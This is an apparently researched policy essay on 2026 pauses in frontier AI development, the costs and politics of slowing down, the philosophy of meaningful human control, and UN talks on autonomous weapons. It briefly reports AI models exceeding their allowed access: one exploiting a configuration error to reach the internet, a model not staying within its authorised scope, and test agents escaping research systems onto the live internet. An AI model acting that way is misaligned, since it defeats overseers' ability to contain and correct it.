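A company can favour safety work more easily than a whole society can. Anthropic exempts safety research from its 14-day wait. When OpenAI moved its work to more secure systems in August, it prioritised safety and alignment research, while much of the other work on its newest model stayed paused.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in research clusters for any task that could execute code or use internet tools, then gradually let the work resume. On 7 August it paused some internal activities involving Astra, an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities, because those activities did not meet its new security requirements, as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* reported.

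In the best-known pause, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the pause on 18 August. Smaller-scale training continued (Fortune, 2026). The company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

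On 20 September OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models, after one of them had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that both activities resumed on 1 October.

OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra for longer. It had planned a public release in October, but the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in late September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, still described the model as held back.

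Withholding a model from release restrains a company less than pausing training does. Elon Musk expected companies to continue research while keeping new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company can still use an unreleased model in its own research, so withholding it may protect outsiders without slowing the company down.

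In August, Anthropic paused its external hacking tests and some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It has since delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay was still in force in early December, and Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, has said the company will extend it if necessary.

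Anthropic has also paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. The pause followed an autumn of releases. The Bulgarian news site Actualno observed that both companies had kept releasing frontier models while they talked about pacing, and that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November.

All these pauses were voluntary, and each company decided when it had done enough. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called OpenAI's August pause a positive sign. She argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long that is. This is sensible, but the company judging whether it has met the standard also loses money while it waits.

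Embedded evaluators could check this. Six researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, have had employee-like access to new Claude models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes the evaluators but thinks the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

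### What a delay would cost

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right, each year of delay means more people die of diseases that AI could have cured.

A rough calculation gives the reduction in extinction risk that would justify a delay. About 60 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of the 8 billion now alive. If advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year delay would mean 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold would fall to 0.075 points.

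Many people who worry about extinction from AI would gladly accept a year's delay to reduce the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that a year would do nothing to reduce it, would still reject the delay, so most of the disagreement is about the risk and how well anyone would use the time. A pause on training would leave existing models in use, so people would keep some of AI's benefits.

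### Rivals who keep going

In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement among AI developers that they might need to slow down, but that no single laboratory could risk slowing alone. Google has not obviously slowed. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Amodei's plan, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

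Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the lead over China is six to twelve months, a six-week delay by all the American companies would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of it. In September he hoped that slowing down could provide "an extra year or two" for safety research, which would use up the whole lead. Slowing down American companies can't provide that much time unless the lead grows or China slows down too.

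The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China while also restricting its access to advanced chips and guarding against model theft. The restrictions may make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* describing Amodei's call as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds.

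Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if the question is whether China would push the frontier much further by itself. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei should support one if rivals were his only objection, but he probably would not, since he also opposes a pause because of AI's benefits and because he believes people can build it safely. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find out if it was wrong.

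President Trump finds the objection about rivals decisive. Romero reports that he rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and CBS News reports that he said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Yet his administration had already restricted some models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that export controls had made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities.

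The administration therefore seems to object more to a general limit on speed than to restraint itself. Its voluntary accord with AI companies in September also encouraged outside evaluation. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which could improve the chances of a law like Amodei's, but Trump could veto it.

### Who would hold the brake?

Anyone able to stop AI development everywhere would have a lot of power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the leading companies to write the rules and use them to keep out competitors.

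Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, fear that the regulator would be too weak. They think nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so officials who judge models one by one would let companies proceed dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

Both worries are about discretion, since an official who judges each model can favour a company or give in to it. A flat ban on training above some amount of computing power would leave officials less to judge. But enforcing it worldwide would mean closely monitoring data centres and pressuring countries that refused to join. Buterin designed his all-or-nothing approvals to prevent favouritism, though the three bodies giving them could still switch off most of the world's AI.

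Amodei would spread the power out by letting American states pass stricter laws than Congress and by keeping companies liable for harm even when they had followed the rules. He can also argue that without regulation a few companies make these decisions alone. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, likes many of the proposals but doubts Anthropic means them. He says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and narrowed the government's power to block dangerous models. If that description is fair, Anthropic has lobbied for something close to the opposite of what Amodei's essay proposes.

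### Catching up afterwards

A pause on training can lead to a sudden jump if chip factories and researchers keep working during it. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run quadruples every year. Without a pause, a company trains models with 1, 4 and then 16 units of computing power in successive years. If it skips the middle year, it goes straight from 1 to 16. The 16-unit model arrives no later, but nobody has spent a year studying the 4-unit model. This should especially trouble Amodei, who calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into building AI well.

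A longer pause causes a larger jump. At the same growth rate, computing power rises by about 17% in six weeks, so Anthropic's delay would cause only a small jump. A waiting period for every new model causes less of a jump than one long stop, since it slows each generation a little. Governments could also lift a long pause in stages, or restrict chip production as well, although that would cost more and require more enforcement. If researchers used the pause to learn how to control much stronger models, a large jump afterwards might be acceptable.

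### Restraint as a means and as an end

One sign that restraint is a means rather than an end is that its supporters would lift it once people learned to control the technology. OpenAI's September pause was plainly a means. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and some escaped onto the live internet. It fixed the weaknesses they had used and resumed training. Restraint is also a means in the 2023 letter and Amodei's proposals, which call for using the time to develop safety methods and outside checks. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for control over the pace first, so that restraint becomes possible later.

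The ban proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence is also mostly a means to an end. It would last until scientists agreed that people could control superintelligence, which might never happen, and until the public supported lifting it. The second condition, however, would give the public control over whether anyone builds superintelligence, even if it were safe.

Sanders and Casar propose restraint both as a means and as an end. Their pause on advanced AI is a means, because it would last only until federal rules were in place. Their ban on superintelligence is permanent, which makes restraint an end in legal terms. Casar's reason for the ban is still about control, since he wants to ban "AI too powerful for humans to control". If researchers showed that people could control superintelligence, his reason would disappear, but the ban would remain until Congress repealed it.

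## What makes human control meaningful?

A ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control" needs a test of whether people control a system. Campaigners against autonomous weapons pointed out more than a decade ago that putting a person nominally in charge is not enough. They asked for "meaningful" human control, and philosophers and engineers have since tried to work out what that requires.

### Where the phrase came from

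In March 2013 the British government promised Parliament that its weapons would always operate under human control. A minister repeated the promise in a debate that June (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). He said a few defensive systems could already work automatically, but that a person always helped set the parameters. He seems to have thought someone could control a weapon by setting its limits beforehand, without seeing what it fired at.

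Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate that April. Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, wanted international law to require such control over "individual attacks". It saw the government's promise as a useful start but found the policy behind it confused, according to a summary by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. In a briefing for MPs, Article 36 (2015) explained that it had added "meaningful" because control had to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

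*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) quotes a similar example from a 2015 primer by the defence researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, of someone "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". The attack can't happen without this person, so in one sense they control it. But they know nothing about the target and have no time to think, so they would press the button whatever the target was.

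Calvert's *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025) reports that Horowitz and Scharre also criticised people for continuing to use the phrase without agreeing on what it required. The lack of agreement arose partly because people soon dropped the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that some readers then took the phrase to mean control over weapon systems in general. The difference can be large for a weapon like Israel's Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar to destroy. A commander who decides when to launch it has some control over the weapon, but perhaps very little over what it attacks in the eighth hour.

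Amoroso and Tamburrini explain in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the vagueness was useful because governments could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was. Britain's definition required a machine to understand high-level intentions, which no existing weapon can do, while the American definition was so broad that it arguably covered landmines. Governments could discuss how much control people should keep without first agreeing on a definition.

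### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, wanted a theory that engineers could use in their designs. They started from the debate on free will, in which philosophers ask how much control people need over their actions to be responsible for them.

Some philosophers think responsibility requires a special power to escape the influence of genes, upbringing and circumstances. Machines presumably lack this power, so on this view people might lose responsibility for a decision as soon as they handed it to a machine. Others, called compatibilists, think people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. The compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that responsibility requires "guidance control", which has two conditions:

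1. The process by which the person decides responds to reasons. Given a strong reason to act differently, the person would recognise it and act on it in a wide enough range of circumstances. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces, who agrees that he should go out and help an injured neighbour but can't, fails this condition.
2. The process is the person's own, because they accept that their decisions affect the world and that others may judge them for it. A brainwashed person fails this condition. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets it, and can't blame the coin.

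Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people decide and act. They apply the two conditions to the whole system of people, machines and rules, and call the resulting conditions tracking and tracing.

### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose rain interrupts a Wimbledon final between Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal, and the BBC shows the previous year's final, in which Federer beat Nadal. A viewer mistakes it for the live match, sees Federer win and switches off. Federer then wins this year's final too. The viewer's belief that he won is true and she had good grounds for it, but she doesn't know that he won, because she would have believed it even if he had lost. To track a fact,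 she must believe it if it is true and not believe it if it is false.

Machines can fail in the same way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. It was actually detecting the snow in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

A weapon under meaningful control would have to detect the facts that matter, such as whether children are near the target, and then act as the relevant people have reason to want. If the facts or the reasons changed, its behaviour would change too. It would not have to understand morality or be infallible, though someone would have to decide how reliable it must be. Whether a machine tracks something can also depend on who is using it. For example, a fuel gauge that reads 10% too high misleads a crew only if they don't know about the error.

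The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also be able to understand that others may justly blame them for those effects. They need not be present, or even able to act, when something goes wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

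The same person must meet both parts. Suppose a weapon's programmers know exactly where it fails, but assume that using it properly is the commander's job. The commander accepts that job but overestimates the weapon because her training was inadequate. Nobody has acted in bad faith, but no one person both understands the weapon's limits and feels responsible for what it does, so on this account the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

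### A drowsy driver and an empty shuttle

Strictly, a human is "in the loop" if they must approve each of a machine's actions, and "on the loop" if they watch and can intervene. Many people use "in the loop" for both.

Suppose a test car is driving itself through a city at night. A safety driver sits with her hands on the wheel, ready to take over, so there is a human in the loop in the loose sense. After five uneventful hours she is nearly asleep. The car's software is bad at recognising people who cross the road away from a crossing. If someone steps out, there is an overwhelming reason to brake, but neither the car nor the driver would do it in time, so the system fails the tracking condition. It also fails the tracing condition, because the engineers know about the weakness but count on the driver to make up for it, while the driver thinks the car can see everyone.

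Her drowsiness alone would not fail the tracing condition. If she had known about the weakness and still come to work exhausted, her responsibility would trace back to that choice, as the drunk driver's does.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that simply declaring the driver or a software engineer responsible would not satisfy the tracing condition, which requires the responsible person to have suitable training and a system that makes it feasible to act.

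Imagine a slow shuttle between a station and a hospital, with no driver and no remote operator. It runs in a fenced lane, brakes for anything in front of it, and continues to the next stop if it loses its connection. An engineer who has tested how it fails decides whether it may run, and knows she will have to answer for an accident. This shuttle could well satisfy both conditions with nobody watching it, in large part because of the fence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that a vehicle unable to deal safely with cyclists might still be under control if the road layout kept cyclists away from it.

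The taxis that stopped in Wuhan also had no drivers, but they did not track their passengers' obvious reason for wanting to get off an elevated road.

In the debate over weapons, some scholars insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Another, Mark Roorda, argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets and weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control from far away and well in advance, but doubt that following a procedure ensures that a commander understands the weapon. She would have to judge, among other things, whether it could obey the laws of war where it would be used, whether the enemy could hack it and whether her staff could switch it off at once.

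### Four properties for designers

Tracking and tracing are still abstract for someone who has to build a machine. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, including van den Hoven, propose four properties that designers can work on. They apply these properties to a self-driving car supervised by a driver and to software that scores job applicants from recorded video interviews.

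1. **Explicit moral limits.** Designers specify where people ought to use the system as well as where it works, and keep it within those limits. For the hiring software, they would have to consider the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the applicants' interest in deciding how to present themselves.
2. **Compatible pictures of the situation.** The people and the machine need compatible information about the task and each other's abilities. A car becomes dangerous if its driver thinks the software is steering while the software is set to leave the steering to the driver.
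3. **Enough ability and authority.** Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager with the final say on hiring has authority, but if she signs off the software's recommendations without assessing anyone herself, she can't use it properly.
4. **Links between the machine's actions and people's decisions.** People should know that they are responsible when they make a decision, and others should be able to find the decisions behind any outcome. For example, a car that pulls over after detecting a crash should remind its driver of the duty to help the victims.

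The third property is probably the most useful for detecting control in name only. An organisation can give someone authority with a signature, but that person needs time, information and practice to be able to use it. The fourth property is stricter than the original tracing condition, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge, because it requires designers to keep records that others can inspect.

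They consider all four properties necessary, but not sufficient even together. Each property also comes in degrees, and they do not say how much is enough. Calvert describes an attempt to score how much meaningful control each person involved with an automated car can exert over it. Such a score could help a regulator compare two designs, but someone would still have to decide what score is high enough.

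### Matching control to the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini think no single level of human control suits every weapon. They start from three requirements: a person must be able to prevent a malfunction from killing civilians, a court must be able to hold someone criminally responsible for a war crime, and a human must make the decision to take a life. They then distinguish five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

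| Level | What a person does | Where this might be enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Any weapon |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that a program suggests | Any weapon |
| 3 | Approves or rejects a target that a program selects | Targets people chose during planning, or places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| 4 | Watches, and can stop an attack | Defence against objects, such as incoming missiles |
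| 5 | Sets the mission and has no further part | Nowhere |

The required level of human control depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. A weapon that learns or searches for long periods is harder to predict, so it needs closer control. Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and states could use less control only for weapons and uses they had jointly agreed to exempt. Amoroso and Tamburrini confine level 4 to defence partly because a supervisor can't keep up with very fast attacks. Level 4 also worsens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

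Britain's air force made a similar choice with its Brimstone missile. An early version worked only autonomously, which did not fit the rules for using force in Afghanistan. The air force had it modified so that a person could select the target with a laser.

The graded model is stricter than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, which leaves open that a highly autonomous weapon could be under meaningful human control. In practice, the two would often lead to the same conclusion. A commander who launches a Harpy can't know whether an enemy will later park a mobile radar beside a hospital, so the weapon would probably fail the tracking condition too.

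The remaining disagreement is moral. Even if a weapon responded perfectly to every relevant reason, nobody would decide whether a particular person should die, and Amoroso and Tamburrini consider that an affront to human dignity. The philosopher Susanne Burri sees nothing disrespectful in an algorithm attacking an enemy soldier, just as a lion isn't inconsiderate when it hunts its prey. But a lion has no commander who could have chosen differently, so the comparison doesn't show that a commander who uses such a weapon has done nothing wrong.

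It is also sometimes unclear who made the decision. If someone fires several missiles at a specific line of tanks, and the missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank, Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as level 1. They don't count a missile that searches for targets inside a box drawn on a map as level 1. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on how precisely a person must describe a target to count as having chosen it.

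### Whose reasons should a machine follow?

The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would settle this case by case. They suggest that a self-driving car should follow traffic law and some unwritten conventions, but perhaps not a driver's personal version of them.

This flexibility has the odd result that whether a machine is controllable depends on who is using it and what for. They argue that current autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition because the weapons can't follow the reasoning that the laws of war require. Yet they also say that a commander who deliberately uses such a weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control over it, since it does what she wants. A law-abiding commander would lack control over the same weapon. This is consistent because the two commanders have different reasons.

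Kozlovski examines three attempts to narrow down the reasons:

- Herman Veluwenkamp would have machines respond only to good reasons, whatever the user's motives. A car would then refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed out of revenge. But it might also refuse to drive a gambler to the casino to bet his child's college fund, and many people would say that isn't the car's business.
- Designers could use the explicit moral limits proposed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues to rule out judgements about a passenger's destination. The gambler would get his ride.
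- Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank reasons by how directly they influence the machine's behaviour. A driver called Lucy wants to take the wheel, which is an immediate reason, so the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, her wish conflicts with the more distant reason of safety, and the car takes control back.

All three need someone to first make a moral choice about which reasons are good, where the limits lie, or which distant reasons can override a driver. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept this and say that reasonable people may disagree. Engineers can build a car to follow the choice, but their expertise doesn't determine which choice is right.

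### When the reasons don't settle the answer

Even people who agree on whose reasons count may find that those reasons do not favour one option. Kozlovski borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, but they aren't exactly equal. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the matter, and often it wouldn't. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and thinks it is common. An officer deciding how to treat mutinous soldiers, for instance, has to weigh justice against expedience, and deterrence against reconciliation. A computer could give each consideration a number and add them up, but the numbers would be invented.

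According to Kozlovski, this is a problem for both tracking and tracing. None of the three approaches to tracking specifies what a machine should do when the relevant reasons permit several options. For tracing, he imagines a system that recommends giving an organ to patient A instead of patient B. If the system cites A's age, the doctor still can't explain why age should outweigh the reasons in favour of B, so she can report the recommendation but can't properly justify it.

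The objection seems weaker against tracking than against tracing. A system that rejects every clearly worse option and picks one of the rest still responds to reasons, much as a sensible person does when choosing a career. But the doctor has to answer to patient B's family and needs to be able to say who made the choice and how.

Some theorists think AI systems should make no recommendation in such cases. Kozlovski worries that the systems would be of little use if these cases are common. A system could also tell the doctor that both patients are suitable and leave the choice to her, or the hospital could adopt a public rule, such as time on the waiting list. Patient B's family could then question the doctor or the rule. There is no time to consult anyone when a car has half a second to react, so its designers would have to choose in advance and record their choice.

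### Does responsibility make a system safe?

One objection to the account is that it grew out of a theory of responsibility, and knowing whom to blame does not prevent an accident. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that tracing also requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm before it happens. Tracking helps too, since a machine that fails to detect a pedestrian isn't responding to the reasons for braking.

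Still, a person can understand a risk, accept responsibility for it and take it anyway. A system that makes a million decisions a year and responds correctly to the relevant reasons in 99.99% of them will make about 100 mistakes a year. That may be acceptable if each mistake delays a parcel, but not if one of them could kill thousands of people. The two conditions do not set an acceptable error rate, so a safety standard has to come from somewhere else.

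Safety does not guarantee meaningful control. A machine that reliably achieved good results without responding to the relevant people's reasons would fail the tracking condition. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI, and that designers also need other aims, such as protecting human rights.

### From one machine to general-purpose AI

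These ideas work best when designers can list the situations a machine will face. A self-driving taxi has to deal with roads, weather and pedestrians, and traffic law supplies many of the relevant reasons. A general-purpose AI system might draft a will or test a company's computer security, for people who want incompatible things. Nobody can write out the moral limits for all of its uses in advance.

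Kozlovski describes tracking as a form of the alignment problem, so for a general-purpose system, the tracking condition mostly restates what alignment researchers are still trying to achieve.

Kozlovski says the account is deliberately vague about how much the tracing condition requires someone to understand, so that it can suit different settings. If it is enough to know that a model sometimes behaves unpredictably, any chief executive who admits this and accepts the blame can satisfy the condition. But probably nobody can satisfy it if it requires knowing how the model reaches its answers. The reasoning a language model writes out doesn't solve this, because it can look convincing without being how the model reached its answer.

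Applying the account to each use of a model is more practical. Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose model only to draft discharge letters. The model can't send anything, and a doctor who knows its usual mistakes has time to check each letter. The hospital can set limits for this use and say who is responsible for it.

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) suggests sorting tasks by risk. AI could do low-risk work alone and medium-risk work under supervision, and people would make the final decision in high-risk work. This suits separate tasks like the discharge letters. It suits AI agents less well, because an agent can attack someone's computers through a series of steps that each look harmless, such as reading a web page, writing a script and sending a request.

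Written limits also do little unless something enforces them, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues require designers to define a system's limits and keep the system within them. Enforcing them is much harder for an agent that can run code and use the internet than for a shuttle in a fenced lane.

Even the hospital may have the same problem as the programmers and the commander. The company that built the model knows more about where the model fails, while the hospital knows more about its patients and staff. Satisfying the tracing condition would require the company to tell the hospital about the failures that matter for discharge letters, or the hospital to find them through its own tests.

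## What do governments require when they demand human control?

Nearly every government that discusses autonomous weapons says people should keep some control over them. Russia said so at a UN meeting in September 2026 and added that states should choose their own "forms and methods" of control, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Governments disagree mostly about wording, because a weapon can meet the requirements of one phrase but not another.

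### Judgement rather than control

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

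US Defense Department policy allows autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve most of them twice, before development and before use. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions, and trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions off. If the weapon can't finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or ask for instructions. Supervised defences against incoming missiles don't need the senior approval, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for other weapons when the military need is urgent.

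"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning. American officials say the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and the setting. The Congressional Research Service explains that a person can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't have to control it manually.

Suppose a commander sends twenty drones into a square 30 kilometres across to destroy any air-defence radar they find over two hours. If the drones have passed review and she has good reason to think that only the enemy has radars there, this could well satisfy the directive. It would probably not satisfy Article 36, which wanted meaningful control over individual attacks, because she can't know what will be next to a radar when a drone attacks it, perhaps an hour and a half later.

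The American preference for "judgment" over "control" has a good argument behind it. A soldier who aims an unguided bomb by hand has plenty of control in the ordinary sense, but a missile that steers itself may do what he intended far more reliably. However, the American phrase sets no minimum, and the department that wants the weapon decides what is appropriate. The United States has also sometimes accepted the word "control". In 2022 it was one of 70 countries that made a joint statement calling for "appropriate control, judgment and involvement", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits*.

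### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the choice between "control" and "judgment" began to matter in contracts for AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo in January on speeding up the military's use of AI. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* lists the memo among several discouraging developments. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, which already had a defence contract, refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

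Amodei did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. In a public statement on 26 February, he wrote that they might prove critical for national defence, but that today's AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful uses to permit. "Involvement" requires less than "control", since a person who launches a weapon is involved in what it does next even if they cannot control it.

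On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. The published wording bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But the main department policy, Directive 3000.09, requires judgement instead of control, so this clause may rule out very little. OpenAI also pointed to other safeguards, such as running its models only in the cloud, which would make it hard to put a model inside a drone.

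Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate supply-chain designation while that case continued. Neither ruling was final or addressed how reliable an AI weapon has to be. In the short term, Anthropic kept its limits and the Pentagon found a supplier whose limits depend partly on the Pentagon's own policy.

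### What the experts agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. In 2023 they gave a group of government experts three years to draft "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty.

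By December 2025 the draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That wording was already a compromise, and it left open the most important question, which is when people must exercise this judgement and control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked whether they must always do so while a weapon is choosing and attacking a target, or whether doing so beforehand could sometimes be enough. If it is enough, the commander with twenty drones may have done everything required of her.

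The group finished in the first days of September 2026. On the second-to-last day the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said he had deleted a paragraph because of a dispute over "shall" and "should". Some delegations would not accept "shall", because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" risked weakening duties that states already had (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). Austria said afterwards that a few delegations had brought many of the changes at the last minute.

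Türkiye's delegate quoted the final report as requiring "control and human judgment". The chair used nearly the same words when he presented the report, and said the requirement was there to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. Read strictly, "human" in this phrase describes only the judgement. The report also describes how people are to exercise both, which limits the significance of the word order. But a state could argue that software which keeps a weapon inside a boundary provides the control, and that the officer who drew the boundary provided the judgement.

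After Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, the report no longer refers to ethics, to design and development, or to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable (Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026)). In August the Red Cross had asked states to keep the requirements on predictability and reliability because they were "essential to ensuring that human control is meaningful" (ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026)).

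A weaker requirement about understanding remained. The chair had decided that understanding was difficult to ensure, so he changed the text to require only that a weapon's use and effects "can be understood". This is a reasonable concession to how people learn, but on a loose reading a weapon would meet the requirement if one engineer at the manufacturer could explain it and the commander could not.

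The experts were more exact about which weapons the report covers. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated that what matters is what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. Officers choose the target if they pick out a particular formation for the weapon to attack, but the weapon selects the target if they give it a category, such as tanks, and it determines which ones to attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini draw a similar line between a specific row of tanks and a box on a map.

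Türkiye then said it interprets "control and human judgment" as creating no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct control. Under this interpretation, a weapon could also act autonomously within mission limits that a person had authorised earlier. If other states interpret the report the same way, it calls for roughly what the American directive already does. The side-event schedule from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, included a session that week on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

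### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiating a treaty has grown, though the resolutions that show it are not binding. In 2025, 156 states voted in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, for a resolution asking CCW members to complete the experts' text "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots (2025)). In October 2026, 163 states backed a stronger resolution that called for negotiations on an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

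Despite the votes, CCW members reached no binding agreement when they met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The American and Russian governments argue that existing law is sufficient. Others see a gap because the laws of war place duties on states and people but not on machines, as the experts' chair told Reuters in a March report carried by ThePrint.

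European governments wanted different things. Austria warned in September that another mandate to deliberate would settle nothing. Switzerland called that week's draft the minimum it could accept. France accepted the draft but pointed out that it was not a treaty. Britain wanted a new mandate that preserved the consensus, which in practice meant one that the United States and Russia would accept.

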